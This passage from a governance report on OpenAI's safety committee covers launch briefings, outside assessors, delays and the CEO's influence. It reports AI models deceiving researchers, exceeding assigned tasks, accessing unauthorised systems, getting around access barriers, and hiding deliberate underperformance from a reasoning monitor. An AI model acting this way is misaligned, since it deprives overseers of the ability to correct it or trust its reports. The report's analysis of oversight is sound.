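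Outsiders can't tell who is right. The three have an interest in defending themselves, and a company is entitled to protect confidential information even from people with good intentions. The committee can ask management for the evidence instead of relying on either account. It has a particular reason to do so, because two of the three had worked on an investigation that OpenAI said the committee was overseeing.

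Whatever the truth about the dismissals, the letter contains several things that a safety committee would want to know:

- Korbak had worked on finding the cause of a drop in "chain-of-thought monitorability" in models of Astra's class. This is how well people can spot bad behaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The three urge OpenAI not to make changes that reduce it further.
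- The company was still developing its rules for working with outside investigators while the Hugging Face investigation was under way.
- Their former colleagues are now afraid to raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and do not know which conduct could cost them their jobs.

The point about fear matters most for briefing. If staff think candour is dangerous, the committee's "regular engagement" with them will produce little more than polite meetings. The authors are not neutral on this, but the committee could check it within a week by talking to staff privately.

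Korbak and colleagues also mention that Balesni had discussed his work on monitorability with board members, so some staff could evidently reach the board without a formal briefing. It is unclear whether those board members sat on the committee. Only people who are senior or confident enough tend to use informal channels like this.

The letter came late as a source of information, since Astra had already been on the market for five weeks. A public letter from people who have already lost their jobs is also a poor model for a reporting channel, because few employees will want to follow their example. The committee does not appear to have replied in public. It could have answered without taking a side, for instance by confirming it had read the letter and telling current staff how to contact it in confidence.

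### Outside assessors inside OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations whose staff would examine its models from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary on the agreements, quotes their terms at length:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
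| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and later the company's monitoring |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception |

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has the most clearly defined way to reach the committee. Under the terms in its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce takes disputes about access or redactions first to its contact at OpenAI, and can then take them to executives and the committee. If that fails, it can go to the committee directly. The committee will also receive the complete, unredacted findings.

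Under this arrangement, the directors will see information that no outsider gets. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from the public report, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the committee will see both. After the events of July, results about internal models are what the committee has been missing.

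The right to escalate, however, is written mainly for disputes about the conditions of the work. The published terms do not say whether "raise concerns" includes an urgent danger that an assessor happens to discover, though it would be sensible to read them that way. OpenAI also approves the individual assessors and decides on any request for more access. To protect itself, Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, and it is taking no payment from the company.

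It is less clear whether the other three can go to the committee. Apollo will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It may publish unfavourable findings, but it can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. That restriction makes a private report to the committee more valuable, because what employees say in conversation is often the first sign of trouble. METR sets its own priorities within the training run it is examining. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than to an independent source for directors.

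In September, Altman had promised outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall short of that promise, and Transluce writes that its own access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks from early December, so its findings will arrive in January at the earliest. They will concern the quality of OpenAI's tests in general, which will help directors decide how much to trust the next launch briefing but will not replace that briefing.

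A committee should hear from both the assessors and employees such as the three researchers. Employees know about the latest events and their colleagues' worries, but they can lose their jobs. Assessors are harder to intimidate and can compare OpenAI with other developers, but they see only what their agreement allows and leave when it ends. The committee should also ask all four assessors for the terms that Transluce obtained.

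### A model briefing

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends a reporting system for a different setting, a single AI project run by the US government. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders and board at regular intervals, such as every quarter; whenever the computing power behind a model, adjusted for more efficient methods, has grown by a set amount; and whenever a model shows one of a list of specified capabilities. The threshold for reporting a capability would be well below the threshold for pausing work on it.

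That gap between reporting and pausing is the most useful idea for a company committee. Reporting should be easy and routine, because if staff only have to tell directors about problems serious enough to stop a project, they will tend to persuade themselves that nothing is that serious.

For a launch, a full briefing should contain:

- the planned launch date, the reason for that date, and who will get access;
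- the Capabilities Report and Safeguards Report in full, with a summary of a few pages;
- every test the company planned, including those it dropped, failed to finish or scored differently from the way it had intended;
- outside testers' findings in their own words, and what they did not have the time or access to try;
- any change since the last model in how well staff can monitor the model's reasoning;
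- every safety incident since the last briefing, including incidents in training, internal use and testing by partners;
- the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the strongest objection that any member of staff raised, with management's reply;
- the decision that management wants from the committee, and what would make the company withdraw the model after launch.

The list includes objections because a briefing that reports only the final view hides how close the decision was. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests letting a dissenting employee stay anonymous by having someone else present the objection. A company could easily adopt that.

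A single document shortly before launch would be too late, since by Kolter's account members often need more data. This timetable leaves room for at least one round of questions:

| When | What the committee receives | Latest date for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Within a day of management suspecting that a model has reached a new danger threshold | A one-page notice | August 8 |
| Before the remaining tests begin | The list of tests and the pass marks | Depends on the tests |
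| 14 days before launch | The full briefing, with any gaps marked | August 20 |
| 3 days before launch | Answers to questions, late results and the final recommendation | August 31 |

The dates for Astra show that the timetable is demanding but possible. OpenAI would have had 13 days after its first finding to prepare the full briefing, and some of the safeguards would not have been ready. It could have sent what it had and marked the rest as missing. If the missing parts had not arrived by August 31, OpenAI would have had to delay the launch. Two weeks is a judgement, and a committee with its own staff might need less time, while one whose members are all busy elsewhere might need more. Minor updates should not need this process.

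Between launches, the following events should each trigger a notice to the committee's chair within 24 hours:

- a model reaches a network or system that the company had barred it from, even if it does no damage;
- agents communicate with one another in a way that nobody intended, or try to avoid monitoring;
- anyone, human or machine, gains administrator-level control of a research system without permission;
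- the company pauses a model's training, testing or internal use for safety reasons, or is about to resume it;
- another organisation reports that an OpenAI model may have harmed it, or an outside tester has an incident with one;
- the head of safety leaves, or the company plans to dismiss someone who is investigating an incident.

The entry about outside testers comes from a separate set of incidents, in which OpenAI models reached the public internet during cybersecurity evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and by Irregular. The institute had deliberately switched on internet access, while Irregular had meant its tests to be isolated. Neither took place on OpenAI's premises, so a rule that covered only the company's own systems would not have applied to them.

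Under these rules, the chair of OpenAI's committee would have received one notice in late May, another by June 28 and a third by July 6, before testing resumed. Staff can observe every trigger, so the person on call does not have to decide whether an incident is important, which is the judgement that went wrong in June.

A large AI company has so many alerts that the chair might soon stop reading them. Some of the triggers may well be too sensitive, particularly the one about agents communicating, and the committee should review the list after a few months. Notices can also be short, stating only what happened, whether it is still happening, and who is dealing with it. Hastings-Woodhouse points to a US government system for urgent intelligence, set up in 1959, which gives critical messages priority over all others. In its first year, it cut the time such messages took to reach the White House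 from nine and a half hours to less than one. If the chair's notices go out through the same automatic system that alerts OpenAI's security staff, no manager has to find time to send them.

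## Using the power to delay a launch

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has asked the company to delay launches at least twice, according to its chair, Zico Kolter. In autumn 2026, OpenAI also delayed parts of one launch, called off another and paused its most advanced training. There is no public evidence that the committee made any of those later decisions.

### The two requests before May 2026

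In November 2025 Kolter would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. On May 12, 2026, he testified in *Musk v. Altman* that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Lopatto and Field, 2026), The Verge's live coverage of the trial, reported the same number. Kolter also said that the committee's requests for data had led to informal delays, and that he had met no pushback.

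The models, dates, reasons and lengths of the two delays are not public. Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI in September to disclose when and how the committee had used its authority, and the company does not appear to have done so.

Even rough dates for the two requests would help. Both came before May 12, so neither can have concerned GPT-6 Astra, but they could have come before or after the October 2025 agreements with the attorneys general. If management waited before the agreements, the committee's authority rested on an unpublished board document at the time, whereas if it waited after them, it was keeping a commitment to two states.

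Kolter is a good source for the number, because he chaired the meetings and other people at OpenAI could contradict him. His claim of "no pushback" is more a matter of opinion. Managers may have complained to one another, or the requests may have been easy to meet. He also had some reason to present the committee as effective, since the trial was about whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission.

Not For Private Gain is usually critical of OpenAI, but based on this testimony it rates the company "compliant" with the clause that lets the committee halt releases. That rating is a little generous, because Kolter described the company agreeing to the committee's requests. There is no public case of the committee delaying a release that the company wanted to go ahead with, which is the situation the clause exists for.

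### GPT-6 Astra

The committee probably held a review before OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on September 3. OpenAI has promised to brief it on major releases, Kolter spoke of a "final review" as a normal step, and skipping that step would be strange for the first model at the Critical level. But this is an inference from the usual procedure, and nobody appears to have confirmed it.

OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it had delayed parts of the release, but did not explain which parts, for how long, or at whose request. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, describes the safeguards but not who approved them. In the system card, OpenAI writes that "we determined" the Critical rating, but "we" could mean its advisory group, its chief executive, either of its two boards, or others at the company.

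凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布知名AI末日论者加入董事会 安全审查持续收紧* (2026), a Chinese news article on Paul Christiano's appointment to the committee, describes the committee as having the final decision on new models, including Astra. That fits the approval right in the 2025 agreements, but the article does not describe the committee using this power. It also notes that Kolter had not commented publicly on the summer's security incidents.

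The published test results at least show what the directors would have had to weigh. Several of them favoured a launch:

- OpenAI gave models very hard hacking problems and planted an easier target in the surrounding test equipment, so that a model could cheat by attacking it. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, mounted a substantial attack on the planted target in more than half of the runs. Astra never did.
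- When a model met a barrier such as an "access denied" message, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%.
- Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to get forbidden hacking help, against 59% for Sol.

Delaying Astra would therefore have left customers with a model that behaved worse, although one less able to do serious damage.

The best argument for waiting was that Astra was much better than Sol at controlling what its written reasoning revealed to a monitor. In one experiment, OpenAI told both models to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide it. A monitor that saw only the written reasoning caught Sol almost every time and Astra less than 11% of the time. OpenAI concluded that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it reliably".

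This weakens the evidence for Astra's lower ratings in particular. Hiding abilities can't make a model look more dangerous than it is, so the problem doesn't undermine the Critical rating for cyberattacks. But OpenAI found that Astra fell short of Critical in biology and short of High in AI self-improvement, and covert underperformance could produce findings like those. There is no sign that Astra covertly underperformed without instructions, and OpenAI found no evidence that it could hide complex reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

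Outside testing of this weakness was also incomplete. The UK's AI Security Institute measured several abilities that could help Astra evade monitors. It did not finish its agentic tests, in which a model works through a long task with tools, and it noted that limited time had reduced the depth of its analysis. A committee could reasonably have asked OpenAI to wait for those tests. It could also reasonably have decided not to, since OpenAI had extended its monitoring to everything Astra did with tools, and the model had behaved well. The public can't tell whether the directors knew the tests were unfinished.

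Six days after the launch, OpenAI added a fuller statement of limitations to the system card, including the caveat that an absence of failures in its alignment tests "does not establish reliability across settings". A committee needs such caveats before it decides. The directors may have had this one in documents that OpenAI hasn't published.

OpenAI did hold back Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, planning to give only a small group of testers access at launch and to widen access later for defensive work. Whoever proposed it, this is a useful compromise for a committee worried about one ability but satisfied with the rest of the model.

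### The September training pause

Later in September, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026), the company had just disclosed that its AI agents had exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation. It had restarted its largest training run on August 28, so it stopped again within about a month.

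OpenAI said training would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". That statement does not specify who must be confident or on what basis. OpenAI had also described its earlier slowdown, in July and August, as something "we" chose to do. Neither account describes a role for the committee. The committee's authority over training is less certain than its authority over launches, which is a further reason not to assume that it ordered either pause.

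### The hold on GPT-6.1 Astra

On September 28, OpenAI confirmed that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, an upgrade it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a Wall Street Journal report on the decision. The model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, but in internal tests it failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks.

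Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said this version "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to balance that against unauthorised behaviour.

News reports disagree about whether this was a delay. Associated Press calls it one. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI would not release the model, and Gangwar calls the launch cancelled. Cancellation seems more accurate, since OpenAI moved on to GPT-6.2 Astra in November and does not appear to have launched 6.1.

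The evidence suggests that management made the decision after staff raised concerns. The Associated Press attributes those concerns to OpenAI's researchers, and an executive explained the decision. This account also matches OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which leaves launch decisions to management. The model may never have reached the committee, because the committee's final review comes near the end of the process and the launch was still at least a few days away.

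The committee could have influenced the decision privately. Christiano had joined it 19 days earlier, but there is no evidence that he affected the result. Unless some appears, the hold should not count as one of the committee's delays.

Forgoing a launch was still a real decision, though probably an easier one than it looked. OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna that same month, so it had new products to sell. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had joined other industry leaders in calling for a slowdown, and AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. A committee would matter most at a company with an ageing product and a rival about to overtake it, where the same decision would be much harder.

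Outside experts welcomed the hold but could not see how OpenAI had reached it. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford asked for "a way to determine how these decisions were made" and for independent oversight, so that such choices would not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. On paper, OpenAI's process is not solely voluntary, because the committee can require it to halt a release. But OpenAI did not mention the committee when it explained the hold, so Barez had little reason to see the decision that way.

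In the same collection of comments, Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, and found it odd that anyone would debate whether to withhold it. He also pointed out that OpenAI had not released enough information to show how likely the model was to cause harm. That information would help show how strict "the bar" is.

### GPT-6.2 Astra

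OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra is dated November 17, seven weeks after the hold. Christiano had been on the committee for almost ten weeks by then, so two AI researchers could have examined a major launch together, which was unusual. There appears to be no public account of what they did. If GPT-6.2 met a standard that GPT-6.1 had failed, someone judged that the unauthorised behaviour had been reduced enough. It would be useful to know whether the directors saw the comparison between the two models.

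The public evidence about who decided is therefore thin throughout:

| Decision | Who explained it publicly | Evidence that the committee acted |
|---|---|---|
| Two delays before May 2026 | Kolter | His testimony |
| Training slowdown, July and August 2026 | The company | None |
| Partial delay and launch of GPT-6 Astra, September 3 | The company | None, though a review is likely |
| Training pause, September | The company | None |
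| Hold on GPT-6.1 Astra, September 28 | The head of safety systems | None |
| Launch of GPT-6.2 Astra, November | The company | None, though a review is likely |

### What two delays can show

It is hard to tell from the count alone whether two formal requests in about two years is too few or a healthy number. The following calculation uses invented figures to illustrate why.

Suppose that OpenAI made 20 launches in the period. A strict committee would delay 15% of them and a lax one 3%, and each launch is independent of the others. If *p* is the chance that the committee delays any one launch, the chance of exactly two delays is

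190 × *p*² × (1 − *p*)¹⁸

where 190 is the number of ways to choose two launches out of 20. For the strict committee this comes to about 0.23, and for the lax one about 0.10. Two delays therefore favour the strict committee by only about 2.3 to 1. Someone who started out thinking that the two kinds of committee were equally likely should end up about 70% confident that this one is strict.

Small changes in the inputs can reverse the answer:

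| Launches | Delays | Committee that the result favours | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | Lax | 2.5 to 1 |
| 20 | 2 | Strict | 2.3 to 1 |
| 20 | 3 | Strict | 13 to 1 |
| 10 | 2 | Strict | 8.7 to 1 |
| 40 | 2 | Lax | 6 to 1 |

Outsiders have only a rough idea of how many launches or delays there have been. OpenAI's three GPT-6 models of September could count as one, two or three launches. The number of delays depends on how many of Kolter's informal delays count. A launch that slipped by a month because the committee demanded a missing test surely should count, but not one that slipped by a day because a director wanted a clearer chart.

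A deeper problem is that the calculation assumes management sends the committee every model it wants to launch. In practice, managers learn what the committee will accept. If a strict committee would delay 15 of every 100 models, but managers foresee 12 of those delays and fix or drop the models first, the committee sees 88 models and delays three, or about 3.4%. That is nearly the same rate as the lax committee's, although the strict committee's standards have affected all 15 models.

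A committee may delay few launches because it rarely objects or because managers submit only models they expect it to approve. GPT-6.1 Astra shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. The number of delays is the same whether managers dropped the model because they expected the committee to refuse it, in which case the committee did its job without having to act, or for their own reasons, in which case it played no part.

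### The details that would tell them apart

More detail about each delay would be much more useful than a longer list of delays. The most useful detail is whether management had wanted to launch. A lax committee may well approve a delay that engineers had already requested, but it will seldom stop a launch that the chief executive wants.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that management had wanted to launch in 80% of a strict committee's delays but only 20% of a lax one's. If management had wanted to launch both times, the odds that the committee is strict would rise from 2.3:1 to about 37:1. If management had not wanted to launch either time, the odds would be about 7:1 that the committee is lax.

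It also matters what condition the committee set, whether the company met it before the launch, and who checked. A company can fail to meet a condition like "Finish the missing test and show us the result", but "Satisfy yourselves that the safeguards are adequate" leaves the decision with the people who wanted to launch. If a committee demands a fix and later accepts a promise to work on it, it has delayed the launch without making the model safer.

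The length of a delay is weaker evidence. A long delay may only reflect slow engineering, and three days may be enough to fix a serious fault.

On these points, the public knows more about GPT-6.1 Astra than about either of Kolter's two cases. The committee's two delays don't yet meet Christiano's standard, which calls for results that outsiders can verify.

### Requesting a delay

A committee can collect these details as it goes, at almost no cost, by writing a one-page record whenever it delays a launch. The record should state:

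- the planned launch date, and whether management still wanted to keep to it;
- the concern, and the evidence behind it;
- the condition, in terms that the company could fail to meet;
- who will judge whether the company has met it;
- the date on which the committee will look at the matter again;
- what happened in the end.

For Astra, the committee might have asked OpenAI to wait until the UK's AI Security Institute had finished its agentic tests or until September 24, whichever came first. The committee would then decide based on the evidence it had. The fixed date matters because OpenAI doesn't control how fast an outside tester works, and without a deadline the delay could drag on for reasons unrelated to safety. If the results were worrying, the committee could extend the delay or allow a narrower launch.

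The committee should also weigh the risks of waiting. Customers will keep using the older model, which may be less safe in some respects, and thieves will have more time to steal the new one. These risks are reasons to make requests specific and sometimes not to delay at all.

Informal delays belong in the same log. Asking for more data is often the best first step, because it is quick and doesn't force anyone to defend a position. But if the request delays a launch, the committee should record the length of the delay and the answer it received. Otherwise, the committee may have its greatest effect through conversations that nobody can later reconstruct.

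Management should also tell the committee about every frontier model it holds back or drops before the final review, and explain why. The directors would then know whether managers are applying the committee's standards on their own, and could ask about a model like GPT-6.1 Astra while its developers are still deciding what to change in the next version.

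## Limiting the chief executive's influence over the committee

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, left the Safety and Security Committee in September 2024, but a chief executive can influence a committee without sitting on it. He can shape who joins the board, control what the members hear, set launch dates that are hard to push back, and count on staff and investors to take his side. There is no public evidence that Altman has used any of these routes to weaken the committee since he left. It is still better to limit them in advance, because a rule that directors write during a dispute looks like an attack on the chief executive.

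### A seat on the committee

Altman was one of the four directors on the committee when OpenAI formed it in May 2024. The timing drew attention to his role because OpenAI had dissolved its Superalignment team, which worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, less than ten days earlier. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, had left and accused the company of neglecting "safety culture and processes" in favour of "shiny products".

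Morris (2024) wrote in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that people might question Altman's oversight role given these criticisms. Morris also described Altman as leading the committee, although Bret Taylor chaired it. The mistake is easy to make because people tend to assume a chief executive leads any group he joins, and employees with a safety complaint might have assumed the same.

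Altman's seat on the committee also gave him too many roles in its first review, which covered OpenAI's safeguards. He ran the company under review, helped write the recommendations and sat on the board that received them.

When the chief executive left the committee, it gained the power to delay launches. Morris saw the departure as an attempt to address possible conflicts of interest. The two changes needed to happen together because the power to delay would have meant little if the person who decides on launches could vote on using it.

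No published rule prevents Altman from returning to the committee. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) keeps the committee's chair off the company's board but sets no such condition for the other members. The nonprofit's board could give him a seat unless the nonprofit's bylaws or the unpublished consent of September 2024 forbid it. That seems unlikely, if only because it would look terrible. A company writing its own rules should exclude all current employees from the committee, and anyone who was an executive there in the last few years.

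### Choosing the directors

Altman still sits on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company. The nonprofit's board appoints the company's directors, so he has a vote on who supervises him unless he steps aside. The nonprofit's board also controls who sits on the safety committee.

Of the nonprofit's 11 directors, only Kolter and Christiano appear to have no seat on the company's board. In an interview for *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), nonprofit law expert Ellen Aprill said of the overlap between the boards that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

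The overlap may also affect what directors think the nonprofit is for. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in May 2026 that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". Not For Private Gain objects that this ignores the commitments OpenAI made in the 2025 agreements. Taylor was answering a question about research staff, so it would be unfair to treat his answer as a complete account of the nonprofit. But the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety, and the chair of both boards should arguably have mentioned that.

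To manage the conflict, the agreements require directors who sit on both boards to take annual training on the duties they owe to each organisation. Outside lawyers and the company's chief compliance officer provide the training. That officer works for the company, so it would be better if the nonprofit hired its own trainer.

How much say Altman has over new directors is not public. A chief executive can strongly influence appointments without formally making them, because he meets many potential directors through fundraising and sales. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*, reports that Vélez and Vince joined in July as the company was considering a stock market listing in 2027. Olson (2026), in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*, had argued in April that the board's newer members were putting more pressure on the company to deliver returns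 to investors.

Rosie Campbell, the former safety employee, testified that the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, according to Piedmont Exedra.

Paul Christiano's appointment is evidence that Altman does not control the board. If Altman had been free to choose, he probably would not have picked someone who warns so openly about the direction of the industry, including OpenAI.

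The agreements require an independent nominations committee for OpenAI's company board but not for its nonprofit board, which matters more for the safety committee. A company could close this gap by having directors who sit only on the nonprofit board nominate that board's new members, and by barring the chief executive from proposing candidates or voting on them.

### Counting the votes

OpenAI does not appear to have published the nonprofit's current bylaws, which should show how many votes it takes to remove a committee member or change the committee's mandate. An early set, from when OpenAI (2017) registered as a charity in California, is public, but it is seven years older than the committee. The count below therefore uses Delaware's default rules, under which a majority of the directors must attend for a meeting to be valid, and a majority of those present decides.

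| Directors of the nonprofit | Number | Also on the company's board |
|---|---|---|
| On the committee: Kolter, Christiano | 2 | 0 |
| On the committee: D'Angelo, Nakasone, Seligman | 3 | 3 |
| Not on the committee: Altman, Desmond-Hellmann, Ogunlesi, Taylor, Vélez, Vince | 6 | 6 |

If all 11 directors vote, any six can remove a committee member or change the committee's mandate. Nine directors hold both seats, three more than they would need. The six who are not on the committee could also do it on their own.

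One of those six is Altman, so it matters a great deal whether he votes:

| Situation | Votes needed | Could the directors outside the committee do it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| All 11 directors vote | 6 | Yes, but only with Altman's vote |
| Altman stays away and the other ten vote | 6 | No, the vote would be tied at five each |
| Only the six directors outside the committee attend | 4 | Yes |
| The bylaws require two-thirds of all directors | 8 | No, they would need at least two committee members |

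Before Christiano joined, the committee had four members, so the directors outside it could have won by five to four with Altman absent. Now they would only tie, and the proposal would fail. This assumes that the committee's members vote together, which they may not, since three of them also sit on the company's board.

The directors could not easily make such a change without meeting, which is how they set out the committee's powers in September 2024. Delaware law requires every director's consent when a board acts without a meeting, so Kolter or Christiano could force the others to meet and debate the change by withholding consent.

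The committee's members would probably be easier to change than its powers. A material change to its powers requires advance notice to California's attorney general, but removing a member doesn't change those powers, so the nonprofit could arguably do it without giving notice. The chair has slightly more protection. The board could replace Kolter, but the new chair could not be on the company's board, and Christiano is currently the only other director who qualifies.

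Removing the chief executive may take broader agreement than removing a committee member. *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026) summarises an analysis by David Schizer, the law professor who testified for Musk. Schizer found that dismissing the chief executive under OpenAI's October 2025 bylaws takes a vote of two-thirds of the nonemployee directors. Before that, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough.

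The company's board now appears to have eight nonemployee directors, so dismissing Altman would take six of their votes, and three could keep him in his job. By comparison, six of 11 directors could remove a committee member under the default rules. Musk's side paid Schizer, and Drecksler's report is a short item in a trade newsletter, so the figure is worth checking against the bylaws. The nonprofit's board could avoid the rule by replacing the company's directors, but most of its members would be voting on their own seats or those of close colleagues.

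A company can protect its committee with a similar rule. At OpenAI, if removing a committee member or cutting the committee's mandate required the votes of two-thirds of all the nonprofit's directors, and the chief executive could not vote, the five other directors outside the committee would need three of its members to agree. Drecksler notes that most governance organisations see such rules as a way for people to entrench themselves, and a weak committee member could benefit as easily as a weak chief executive. Fixed terms of perhaps three years would limit that risk.

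### What the committee hears

Former directors' testimony is the best evidence that a chief executive can weaken a board by controlling its information. Tasha McCauley, who voted to dismiss Altman in 2023, said the board had "buckets of concerns" about him. Piedmont Exedra reports that these included resistance to oversight, lies, and worries raised by OpenAI's own senior leaders. McCauley also described "repeated crisis events" caused by his behaviour, and a culture in which others copied his dishonesty.

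McCauley is not a neutral witness. She lost that dispute and left the board, and the jury heard her recorded testimony in a case against Altman's company. But other evidence supports her main point. In 2023 the board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid", and Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review later attributed his dismissal to a breakdown in trust. None of this shows that Altman has misled the present committee.

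A chief executive can also limit what a committee hears without being dishonest. Management decides who assesses a model's risks, as it did in the summer reorganisation that Constantin reported. It also influences whether employees feel free to speak, which was the main worry in the letter from Korbak and colleagues. A committee could receive accurate briefings and still miss something important because nobody was responsible for it or dared to mention it.

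OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General includes a useful but little-noticed protection for its safety committee. If the nonprofit and the company disagree about what staff, services and access to models the nonprofit reasonably needs, the nonprofit's board has the final say. The committee therefore would not have to persuade the chief executive if management refused it an engineer or access to a model.

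However, it would have to persuade the nonprofit's board, and nearly all of its members also sit on the company's board. A better arrangement would let the committee decide for itself what it needs for a safety review. The board could set an annual limit on the cost, so that the committee does not have to ask for approval each time.

### Setting the launch date

Management usually picks the launch date, and a delay becomes more disruptive with every promise that depends on that date. The sales team tells customers what is coming, partners plan their own products around the model, and engineers prepare to move to the next project. By the time the directors see the final test results, a two-week delay may mean breaking dozens of commitments.

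The launch of GPT-6 Astra is a mild example. Not For Private Gain notes that on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it planned to release the model "soon". OpenAI launched it two days later. It is not publicly known whether the committee had finished its review before the announcement. If it had not, any delay would have been a public reversal, and reporters would have asked what was wrong with the model.

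Plans can still change late, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra. But management seems to have made that change, and managers can change their own plans more easily than a committee of part-time directors can.

The company should not announce a launch date, or sign a contract that depends on one, until the committee has cleared the model. Internal plans can use a range, such as two to six weeks after testing ends. Executives' bonuses should not depend on launching by a particular day either. Salespeople will dislike this, and some large customers need notice, but the company can tell those customers that the date depends on a safety review.

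### The loyalty of staff and investors

A board's legal authority over the chief executive may count for little if staff and investors side with him, as happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman on November 17 and took him back within five days, after which most of the directors who had removed him left. 凤凰网's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reports that more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to follow him to Microsoft. The board could not run the company without them. Even people who had helped bring about the dismissal changed sides. 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026), which draws on a book by the journalist Karen Hao, reports that Mira Murati had told the board about problems with Altman's management and was then the first to sign the employees' letter demanding his return. Ilya Sutskever, the director who had told Altman he was fired, also signed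 it.

A safety committee has an easier task than that board, because a delay does not remove a leader the staff admire, and few engineers would resign over a three-week delay. A chief executive who objected might still appeal to the staff, and the committee would need to be ready for that.

In 2023 the directors publicly explained Altman's removal with little more than a phrase about candour. McCauley testified that the board meanwhile heard reports that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say*, reports experts' view that poor governance was a more likely cause of the episode than bad legal advice. If so, a better-prepared board might have done better. A committee that delays a launch should tell staff why on the same day, in as much detail as security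 allows. It will also have more support if employees already know its members.

OpenAI's staff do not always side with its leaders. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) used internal messages to describe how staff pressure made Brockman retreat. The petition Pacing the Frontier took its name from "pacing", a term that one of the October letter's writers coined before their dismissal. Korbak and colleagues write that 394 OpenAI employees signed the petition. A committee that delayed a launch for good reasons might therefore have more allies inside the company than the board had in 2023.

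The leaders do not always agree about safety. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity* describes Brockman, the company's president, as pushing it towards cybersecurity and a showdown over AI safety. It also reports that in August he phoned Denise Dresser, the chief revenue officer, to tell her that her time at the company was ending after eight months. Someone who can deliver that message to a senior executive could also put pressure on a safety team. The limits on the chief executive's influence should therefore apply to other top managers too.

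Investors are harder for a committee to win over, because a delay costs them money and they usually cannot see the evidence for it. They also have more at stake than in 2023. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. One protection is to have large investors acknowledge the committee's power in writing when they invest, so that if they later complain about a delay, they cannot claim they were not warned.

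### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI has filed its first paperwork for a listing, and its finance chief told employees in August that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner. Selling shares to the public would not by itself take control away from the nonprofit, which appoints the company's directors through a special class of shares, Class N. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to issue more Class N shares and, with some exceptions for another class of stock, to create other shares that can vote on directors.

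Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the nonprofit could sell its entire 26% stake in the company and still control the board. Bracy presents this as a risk to investors, who would own a company controlled by a nonprofit that puts its mission ahead of the share price. But it could help the safety committee, since a nonprofit without a stake would have less reason to want a fast launch.

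The control lasts only as long as the nonprofit keeps the Class N shares, and a board made up mostly of the company's directors decides whether to give them up. The attorney general would get advance notice of a change of control, but the memorandum gives no explicit right to forbid it.

The other weak point is the power to remove company directors. The memorandum gives the nonprofit the "sole" power to appoint directors but does not say "sole" about the power to remove them. If other stockholders can remove directors too, public investors could vote out a board for accepting an expensive delay. The company's certificate of incorporation should establish who has this power, and anyone judging the committee's position after a listing should check it.

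A listing would also put new pressure on directors that no share class can prevent. The share price would react to every delay within minutes, and employees would see their own shares lose value. Even though the directors' duty on safety is only to the mission, they would find the share price hard to ignore.

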